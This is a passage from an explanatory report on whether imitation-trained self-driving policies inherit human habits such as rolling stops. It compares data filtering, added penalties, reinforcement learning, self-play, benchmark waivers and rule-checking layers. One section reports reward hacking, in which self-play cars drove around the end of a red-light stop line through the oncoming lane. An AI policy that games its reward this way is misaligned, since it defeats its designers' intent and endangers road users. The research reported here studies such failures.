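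Even a perfect filter doesn't prevent causal confusion. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, found an example when they retrained a published driving model on ordinary human driving. The model slowed down because its inputs showed that the driver was slowing, not because of anything in the scene. They countered this by hiding the car's acceleration in half of the training samples and adding noise to it in the rest. The drivers had braked for good reasons, so this change to the data corrected an error in how the model copied them.

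### Graders that prefer smooth driving

A rolling stop is smoother than a full stop, so a grader who values comfort may prefer it. Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, tested a similar problem with a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal. In 40 percent of the demonstrations, the arm dropped the object on the way. Bedi selected demonstrations with each of seven automatic quality scores, trained a policy by behaviour cloning on 150 demonstrations from each selection, and counted how often each policy succeeded.

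| Demonstrations used for training | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Only those without the fault | 62.7% |
| Those most similar to their nearest neighbours, including where the arm went | 48.0% |
| An unfiltered mixture | 36.0% |
| Those with the smoothest movement | 27.3% |

When a faulty demonstration was paired with a clean one, the smoothness score rated the faulty one higher about three times in four. The faulty run was competent except for a wrong action at a decisive moment, much like a rolling stop. When Bedi instead added tremors and other small disturbances, some scores detected them easily, and removing them closed the gap with clean data.

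This was a toy simulator, and with only three training runs per method, the drop from 36.0 to 27.3 percent could be chance. The difference between clean and unfiltered data is more reliable. Both used the same objective, so the faulty demonstrations caused about 27 percentage points of failure. Even without them, the policy failed 37 percent of the time, although the program that supplied the clean demonstrations nearly always succeeded. The policy had less exact information about the object's position than the program did, so part of its failure rate is probably due to an imitation gap.

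Automatic graders can check whether driving is legal, but only against the laws that someone has included. *DriveReward* (2026) gives each path a legality score that focuses on red lights and solid lane lines, so a car could roll through a stop sign and still get the top score. In *Commit2Drive* (2026), the rules for labelling recordings initially allowed a car to keep its speed while approaching a red light. An AI model that reviewed the labels flagged the problem, and the team corrected the rule and regenerated the labels. A faulty rule can mislabel a whole dataset, but engineers can fix it in one place, which they can't do with the mistakes of hundreds of human labellers.

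### What filtering throws away

Strict grading also disproportionately removes difficult situations, because people handle them badly more often. Suppose near-collisions make up 1 percent of all clips, and drivers handle 40 percent of them well, compared with 95 percent of ordinary clips. After graders discard every flawed clip, near-collisions make up only about 0.4 percent of those that remain. The policy loses 60 percent of its near-collision examples, even though these are the situations where its decisions matter most.

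For *CurricuVLM* (2025), researchers collected 28,000 simulated demonstrations, all successful. A policy trained on them by behaviour cloning completed 58.6 percent of the road in ordinary scenes and 53.2 percent in dangerous ones. The paper attributes the drop to demonstrations that covered only regular driving. Bad examples can't explain either figure because the training data contained none. The result doesn't show that adding failed runs would have helped.

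Discarding data can help if developers favour hard scenes over tidy driving when choosing what to keep. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) cites an experiment by Bronstein and colleagues, who trained a planner on 10 percent of a dataset, chosen by a model that predicted each scene's difficulty. The planner performed as well as one trained on the full dataset and had significantly fewer collisions. A company can also record situations missing from its data, as Waymo did with school-bus lights in Austin.

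Another option is to keep the difficult scene and replace the bad action. *RefineDrive* (2026) starts from scenes in which a policy fails and searches a bank of human paths for one that is close to the failed plan but safe. It re-checks each path in the new scene, since human paths are not always safe. This keeps rare situations in the data without teaching the policy to handle them badly, provided the check covers the relevant driving rule.

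### Learning from flawed demonstrations without discarding them

One approach is to give worse demonstrations less weight. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) lists several ways to estimate a demonstration's quality, including confidence labels, a small number of quality ratings, comparisons between pairs of demonstrations, and methods that infer each demonstrator's skill. At the example stop sign, giving each roll a weight of 0.05 makes the 800 rolls count as much as 40 full stops. A policy that always takes the most likely action then stops every time, but a policy that samples its actions still rolls through one time in six.

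Weights can also vary within a recording. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) uses a robot's repeated attempts at a task to find the segments in which it made a mistake, and gives those segments less weight. A similar method for cars could keep a driver's careful handling of a cyclist and give very little weight to the rolling stop ten seconds later.

Agreement among drivers is a poor measure of the quality of their demonstrations. One of Bedi's scores rated each demonstration by how well it agreed with the rest of the set. Using that score raised the success rate only from 36.0 to 37.3 percent, even though most of the demonstrations were sound. Most drivers roll through stop signs, so such a score would rate rolling through above stopping.

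Engineers can also condition the policy on quality by attaching a grade to each recording as an extra input, then setting that input to the top grade when the car drives. If all 200 full stops have grade A and all 800 rolls have grade B, a network that matches its data perfectly will stop every time when it receives an A. The objective is still to match people, and the network still trains on every recording. But if no driver handled some rare situation well, the network has no grade-A example of it and has to extrapolate from other examples.

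Learning from rankings goes further. Brown and colleagues (2019) developed an early version in which demonstrations are ordered from worst to best and a network learns a reward $R$ that fits the order. A common way to do this is to model the chance that demonstration $i$ ranks above demonstration $j$ as

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}}$$

If the reward is 2 for a full stop and 0 for a roll, the full stop has an 88 percent chance of ranking higher. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on that reward. The policy may surpass every demonstrator. For example, if drivers who crossed the line more slowly always ranked higher, the learned reward might be highest for a full stop, which none of them made. This method keeps the same recordings but no longer trains the policy to match them, so its success would be evidence that the matching objective was at fault.

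### Synthetic and rule-checked demonstrations

*SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the driving experiment closest to the first half of the test. The team started from about 100,000 recorded scenes and used simulation to move the car somewhere the human driver had not been, such as off-centre in its lane. One of two artificial experts then supplied a path. The first searched for a human-driven path that led back to where the real driver had gone. The second was a planning program that used written rules and exact information about the scene. The team discarded paths that broke traffic rules or failed other checks.

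Two of the models they trained, LTF and DiffusionDrive, learned only by imitation, before and after the new data. On the standard NAVSIM test, they scored as follows out of 100:

| Score | LTF, real data | LTF, with synthetic | DiffusionDrive, real data | DiffusionDrive, with synthetic | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 97.7 | 98.3 | 98.4 | 98.5 | 100 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 94.0 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 100 |
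| Obeying traffic lights | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100 |

Better data reduced the errors without any change to the objective. The human drivers scored 100 on all three measures, so the models had not inherited these errors from them. The better data helped the models copy the drivers more accurately. A harder version of the test waives penalties where the human driver also failed, so a model could repeat a human violation there without being penalized.

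Paths from the rule-following program usually improved the models more than the human-like paths, whose benefit levelled off sooner. LTF, which predicts a single path, began to get worse once there was as much synthetic data as real data, while DiffusionDrive kept improving. Tian and colleagues explain that LTF performed poorly when similar scenes came with several different good paths. This is the averaging problem from the stop-sign example, and adding more good demonstrations made it worse.

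The choice of training scenes matters more than their number. In *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training* (2026), a model trained with 100,000 selected synthetic scenes scored 98.0 for avoiding collisions and 96.1 for staying on the drivable area. With 237,000 unselected scenes, it scored 98.3 and 95.6.

Other methods supplement the human's driving with lawful alternatives. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) supplies up to 256 high-scoring paths for each scene. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025) uses a language model to turn written traffic rules into code. After people test the code, it labels possible paths as compliant or not. With such labels, a scene where the driver rolled through a stop sign could still teach the policy to stop.

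Replacing human drivers with a program doesn't guarantee demonstrations that follow traffic rules. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate a rule-based program in the CARLA simulator. The model kept to a safe speed on icy roads in only 43.6 percent of cases, which they attribute to demonstrations that did not always follow the rules. It also never slowed as required for pedestrians who had priority. The program may have failed to yield too, but the failure could equally come from poor copying, since the model's throttle error averaged 47 percent.

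Zhu and colleagues changed the data in the opposite direction. They took a model that someone else had trained and trained it further on ordinary human driving. They then tested it in 90 simulated events of four seconds each, half of them chosen because the original model had failed there. Traffic-rule violations rose from zero to 5.6 percent of events, and at-fault collisions from 4.4 to 7.8 percent. The imitation objective had not changed, so the cause must have been the new data or the way the model learned from them.

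That looks like an inherited error, but 5.6 percent is only five events, and the figure combines stop signs, crosswalks and other rules. The original model had also stalled in 10 percent of events, which gave it fewer chances to break rules. After the retraining it never stalled, but its plans tended to start at a speed 0.64 metres per second above the car's current speed, up from 0.18. That could carry the car over a stop line regardless of how the human drivers had behaved there. When the team repeated the retraining with NAVSIM's recordings, violations fell from 0.6 percent to zero.

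To test whether human recordings teach a car to roll through stop signs, researchers could take recordings of drivers doing so and use a simulator like SimScale's to make a second version in which the same car stops at the line. They would train one policy on each version with the same objective, then count full stops at new signs, with and without cross traffic. If only the policy trained on the edited version stopped, the original demonstrations would have caused the rolling stops. If both policies rolled through, better recordings alone would not be enough to fix the problem.

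## Changing the training objective

In the second half of the test for what causes a policy's mistakes, engineers keep the original demonstrations and change the training objective. The original objective may be at fault because it rewards the policy for rolling through stop signs as most drivers do. If so, training worked as designed, and the mistake comes from the choice of objective.

The usual remedy keeps the imitation and adds penalties for things the car should not do:

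$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}(\pi)+\sum_j \lambda_j\,C_j(\pi)$$

Here $C_j$ measures how often or how badly the policy $\pi$ does something unwanted, such as hitting another vehicle or crossing a stop line without stopping. Engineers choose the weight $\lambda_j$, and behaviour cloning sets every weight to zero.

### How large the penalty must be

In the example of 1,000 passes at a stop sign, where 80 percent of drivers rolled through, a policy trained on squared error crosses at 4 miles an hour with a loss of 4, while a full stop has a loss of 20. If engineers add a flat penalty $\lambda$ for any speed above zero, a full stop has the lower loss only when $\lambda$ is more than 16. With a smaller penalty, the car still crosses at 4 miles an hour.

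The result also depends on the form of the penalty. If the penalty is proportional to speed, $\lambda v$, the best speed is $4-\lambda/2$, so the car slows as $\lambda$ rises and stops at $\lambda=8$. If the penalty is $\lambda v^2$, the best speed is $4/(1+\lambda)$, which never reaches zero.

| Penalty for not halting | Speed at $\lambda=4$ | Speed at $\lambda=10$ | Speed at $\lambda=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
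| Flat | 4 mph | 4 mph | Halts |
| In proportion to speed | 2 mph | Halts | Halts |
| In proportion to speed squared | 0.8 mph | 0.4 mph | 0.2 mph |

The flat penalty matches the law most closely, but it is hard to train on. Slowing from 4 miles an hour to 3 doesn't reduce the penalty, so a method that improves the policy in small steps may never learn to stop completely. Reinforcement learning is more likely to learn this because the policy tries different actions.

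If a network gives rolling a probability $q$, a penalty of $\lambda q$ makes stopping the most likely action once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.2. A car that samples its actions needs a far larger weight to stop reliably. Even at $\lambda=80$, it would roll through about once in 100 passes, because cross-entropy gives a large loss when the network assigns a near-zero probability to something that people did.

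Penalties work better than filtering when good examples are rare. If only 0.5 percent of the recorded passes were full stops, the flat penalty would have to exceed 24.75 instead of 16. Graders would have to reject more than 99.5 percent of the rolls, up from 75 percent, to make full stops the majority.

The example doesn't single out the objective, though, because correcting the recordings would also make the car stop. The rolling stop depended on both.

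### ChauffeurNet's added penalties

Waymo's researchers tried penalties on a real driving network. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) explains that the expert recordings contained no collisions, so the network had never seen what to avoid. The researchers therefore created examples of bad driving from recorded drives. They shifted the car by up to half a metre midway, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to where the driver had gone. Some of these paths hit other vehicles or left the road, and the team kept them so that the training data included cases where the new penalties applied.

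The penalties applied when the car overlapped another road user, left the road or strayed from the shape of the intended path. The team compared five versions of the network in simulation, running each test 20 times.

| Version | Got past a parked car | Hit the parked car | Recovered after starting off course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| With disturbed drives added | 55% | 45% | 50% |
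| With penalties as well | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Same, with imitation at half weight | 55% | 45% | 100% |
| Same, with imitation ignored in a random half of examples | 90% | 10% | 100% |

The second version changed only the data, and the last three changed only the objective. At first the penalties did not clearly help, since the drop from 55 to 40 percent is only three runs out of 20. The driving improved when the team also gave less weight to matching the human path. In the stop-sign calculation, too, a penalty changes the driving only if it is large enough relative to the imitation loss.

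Behind a slow car, however, the last version did well in 85 percent of runs, compared with 100 percent for the version with imitation at half weight. In two runs, the last version tried too aggressively to get around the car and grazed the edge of the road.

Bansal and his colleagues also measured how closely two of the versions matched human paths on 10,000 recorded examples. The imitation-only network matched them more closely than the final one did, but it drove much worse. How closely a network matched human paths was therefore a poor guide to how well it drove, which supports the critics of the imitation objective.

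But the experts hadn't hit parked cars, so these were copying errors. All five versions stopped for stop signs and red lights in simple tests, and none of the penalties concerned traffic law. The experiment can't show whether a penalty would have removed a habit the drivers did have.

### Imitation with reinforcement learning

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger experiment, also run largely at Waymo, using more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. The policy learned partly by matching the experts and partly by reinforcement learning in a simulator where the other road users repeated their recorded movements. A simple reward penalised the policy for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge, and the penalty grew the closer it came.

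Another model ranked the segments by how likely a collision or near miss was. The table gives results for policies trained on the most difficult tenth of the data. A failure is a segment in which the car hit something or left the road at least once.

| Training method | Failures in the hardest 1% | Failures in all segments | Distance covered, compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
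| Imitation practised in the simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Both combined | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The headline reduction in failures, over 38 percent, comes from the hardest segments, where the failure rate fell from 4.2 to 2.6 percent. Compared with behaviour cloning, the reduction was 55 percent. Across all segments, however, the combined policy did no better than imitation practised in the simulator. It also covered less ground than the human drivers, so it may have been safer partly because it drove more slowly.

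Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their policy has no explicit reward for obeying traffic rules and "inherits this behavior via imitation". It could inherit rule-breaking in the same way. If the San Francisco drivers had rolled through empty junctions, the reward would not have discouraged the policy from copying them, because no other vehicle would have been within a metre. The definition of failure also left out traffic rules, so a car that ran a red light without hitting anything or leaving the road would have passed.

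The team also examined 40 failures from each of two policies, the combined one and one trained by imitation in the simulator. Red-light violations caused one of the combined policy's failures and two of the imitation policy's. Driving in the wrong lane or merging badly caused seven of the combined policy's failures and none of the imitation policy's. The sample is small, but it suggests that a reward for avoiding collisions doesn't by itself teach a car where to be on the road.

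*IGDrivSim* tested a similar remedy for the imitation gap, where the car lacks information that the human driver had. The car lost one point for every time step in which it overlapped another vehicle or was off the road, and this penalty had a weight of 0.05, against 1 for imitation. When the car had the full view, the penalty reduced the share of scenes with a collision only from 22.2 to 21.2 percent. It helped most clearly when the car could see just 4 metres around itself, reducing the share of scenes in which the car left the road from 7.2 to 4.3 percent.

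In four of the six viewing conditions, the penalty also brought the car's path closer to the human driver's. We would expect this if the penalty was correcting copying errors, since the drivers seldom crashed or left the road. If it was correcting a human habit, we would expect it to move the car's path further from the driver's.

### Cars that never saw a human drive

A more drastic change is to train without demonstrations. In self-play, many copies of one policy share simulated roads and learn by trial and error from a reward. If such a policy makes a mistake that human drivers also make, it can't have learned it from recorded drivers.

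*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy that Apple researchers trained in their simulator, Gigaflow, on 1.6 billion kilometres of driving in under ten days. They rewarded the policy for reaching its destination and keeping to its lane, and penalised collisions, harsh movements, and running red lights or stop signs. In later simulated traffic, it averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents.

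Each simulated driver had its own weights for these rewards, and the policy received the weights as an input. Engineers can therefore adjust the policy's driving style after training by changing these weights. For example, reducing its sensitivity to red lights makes it more likely to run them.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained smaller policies in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They set no penalty for crossing a stop line because their map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and most of the signs in Tartu are yield signs.

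When the team tested the policies in the CARLA simulator, stop-sign violations were common. The team watched recordings of 117 violations. In 62 percent, the junction was empty or the car did not need to interact with anyone there. In another 24 percent, the car stopped to give way, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 percent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The policies had learned to stop mainly for cross traffic without any training on human driving, much as Feest's drivers in Berkeley stopped mainly for cross traffic.

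The explanation is probably the same in both cases, since skipping the stop saved time and usually had no bad consequences. Sisask and colleagues rewarded their cars with at most 0.00025 points for each tenth of a second at 2.5 metres per second or faster. A car that spent three seconds below that speed missed out on up to 0.0075 points, and it might also reach its next waypoint, worth 0.25 points, later. Because crossing the line carried no penalty, even that small loss was a reason to keep rolling.

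The policy also resembled people at crosswalks. It stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39 percent of 64 test scenes, which is between the two yield rates given earlier for American drivers, 25 and 44 percent. The settings are too different for a close comparison, but a policy can yield at a rate in this range without learning from human drivers. When the pedestrian was already walking across, the policy stopped 14 percent of the time, passed behind the person 71 percent of the time, and drove across in front of them 15 percent of the time.

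These results weaken any argument that a self-driving car learned a mistake from human drivers just because they make the same mistake. A robotaxi that rolls through empty junctions may have learned this from people, or its reward may have left out the rule to stop.

Gigaflow's policy had almost no stop-sign violations on the same CARLA tests. This is not good evidence that a penalty makes the difference, because Gigaflow's network was about ten times larger and trained on CARLA's own maps. Sisask and colleagues also think the Gigaflow paper contradicts itself about its reward at stop lines.

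### Speeding, and end-to-end models

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) allows a broader comparison of speeding. It lists speed-limit scores, out of 100, for many planners on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving. The paper's own policy comes from a self-play system developed at Applied Intuition, which sells software to developers of self-driving vehicles.

| What drove the car | Speed-limit score |
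|---|---|
| Recorded human driving, replayed | 96.5 |
| Urban Driver (imitation) | 81.7 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 98.3 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 98.5 |
| TerraZero (self-play) | 99.3 |
| Gigaflow (self-play) | 99.9 |

The two policies trained without human examples kept to the speed limit best, which is what we would expect if cars learn speeding from people. But two of the three policies that imitated humans also kept to it better than the human drivers did, possibly because they made less progress along their routes. The third did far worse than the humans, so accurate copying alone can't explain its speeding.

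The wording of a penalty can determine whether a car must stop completely at a stop sign. In TerraZero, Wu and colleagues require the car to stay below a speed threshold for a certain time before it may cross the line. If the threshold is above zero, the car can satisfy the rule without stopping.

Most of these policies receive the exact positions of the vehicles around them. An end-to-end model has to work from camera images, which makes trial and error much slower. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a policy first learns by self-play with exact information, and a camera-based model then learns to copy it using a version of DAgger. This method reached a given driving score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than self-play directly from images.

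The finished model scored higher than the behaviour-cloned models in the comparison, without learning from any human paths. It completed only about half of its test routes on average, and that figure doesn't show how often it obeyed stop signs. The camera-based model also still learns by imitation, so if its teacher's reward left out a rule, it would inherit the teacher's violations, just as a model trained on human driving might inherit a driver's.

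Self-play may not be essential. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a teacher that practised among recorded and rule-based traffic with teachers that also practised against copies of themselves, and found that adding the copies gave no consistent advantage.

### Rules that rewards leave out or get wrong

Some faults come from the reward itself. Sisask and colleagues penalised cars for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane leading into the junction. In about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car had moved into the oncoming lane and driven around the end of the line, a manoeuvre that no driver in the recordings had shown it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward.

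The team suggests a further penalty for being inside the junction on red and another for passing pedestrians who are waiting to cross. They write that they haven't yet found a general way to determine whether a car yielded at a stop line, and suggest learning such behaviour from human data instead.

Self-play can also produce driving that works only among cars that drive the same way. In Sisask and colleagues' tests of two cars approaching a junction, the car on the main road gave way to the one behind the stop line 59 percent of the time. The cars never collided, but a human driver on the main road would not expect to give way. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) found that a self-play policy caused almost no collisions among copies of itself but more collisions among simulated drivers of another kind.

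Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, address this by adding 30 minutes of human driving to self-play. The recordings pull the policy towards human conventions, while a basic reward teaches it to reach its goal safely. Engineers could also check every stop sign and crosswalk in 30 minutes of driving by hand for mistakes the policy might inherit, which they can't do with millions of clips.

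### Rewards for progress

A car that earns nothing for progress has little reason to move, so developers usually reward it in some form. This creates a motive for breaking rules. Suppose skipping a stop saves $t$ seconds, each second is worth $w$ points, and the penalty for the violation is $\lambda$. The car gains by skipping the stop whenever

$$w\,t>\lambda$$

Suppose a stop takes 3 seconds and the penalty for skipping it is 4 points. A car that earns 1 point for each second saved will stop, because skipping the stop would earn it only 3 points. If engineers raise the reward to 1.5 points, the car will roll through, because it would earn 4.5. Neither the formula nor the change involves a human driver. Lu and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in their experiment. A small reward for progress helped the car cover more distance with little loss of safety, while a large one made the driving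 worse.

Waymo's shift to more assertive driving in 2025 would be an example of this if the company achieved it by giving progress more weight, but Waymo hasn't said how it made the change.

### Benchmarks that excuse human errors

Researchers use benchmark scores to choose between policies, so a benchmark also acts as an objective. Benchmarks differ in what they count as good driving. According to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle. nuPlan does not penalise running red lights, but it penalises hard braking and strongly rewards progress, so running a red light can raise a policy's score.

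The harder version of NAVSIM builds human error into the score more directly, because it waives penalties for errors that the recorded driver also made. Suppose a benchmark with this waiver had a rule for stop signs, and human drivers had rolled through 80 of its 100 stop-sign scenes. A policy that rolled through all 100 would lose points in only 20. A policy that always stopped would lose none, so the waiver alone doesn't make rolling the better choice. But if the benchmark also rewarded progress, rolling could score higher than stopping in the 80 scenes where the penalty was waived.

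There is a reasonable case for such a waiver. When a careful driver appears to break a rule, the map may be wrong, or a parked lorry may have left no lawful way past. A benchmark that penalised every such case would favour cars that get stuck. But the waiver treats a driver with a bad habit the same as one who had no choice. Reviewers could check the scenes where the human failed and keep the waiver only where no lawful path existed.

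### Rules that override the policy

Engineers can also check the policy's output without changing the policy, as Aurora does with its invariants and Waymo with its onboard verification layer. Such checks can raise benchmark scores considerably. In the nuPlan results that Wu and colleagues list, the FlowDrive planner scored 85.4 with imitation alone and 93.0 with added guidance and rule-based scoring of its paths. However, nuPlan doesn't account for red lights, so this improvement doesn't measure whether the planner obeys them.

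A layer that selects among the policy's own paths needs at least one of them to be lawful. Suppose the policy samples ten paths at a stop sign, each with an 80 percent chance of rolling through. The chance that all ten roll through is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 percent. If only 0.5 percent of the drivers it learned from had stopped fully, the chance would be about 95 percent. When all ten roll through, the layer has to brake by itself, perhaps abruptly, and this happens more often the stronger the inherited habit is.

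The rule can also be too strict, as in the earlier case of the blocked lane. Exceptions solve that problem, but each one needs testing and gives engineers another chance to make a mistake. Tesla's deliberately designed rolling stop was also a hand-written rule.

A rule layer that makes the car stop fully at stop signs doesn't remove the underlying policy's habit of rolling through them. The layer and the policy may rely on the same map and perception software, so if that software misses a stop sign, the rule isn't applied and the car does whatever the policy learned. Road tests at well-marked junctions wouldn't reveal the habit, because the layer would correct it every time. A company could detect it by recording each time the layer overrides the policy and counting the overrides at stop signs with no other traffic.
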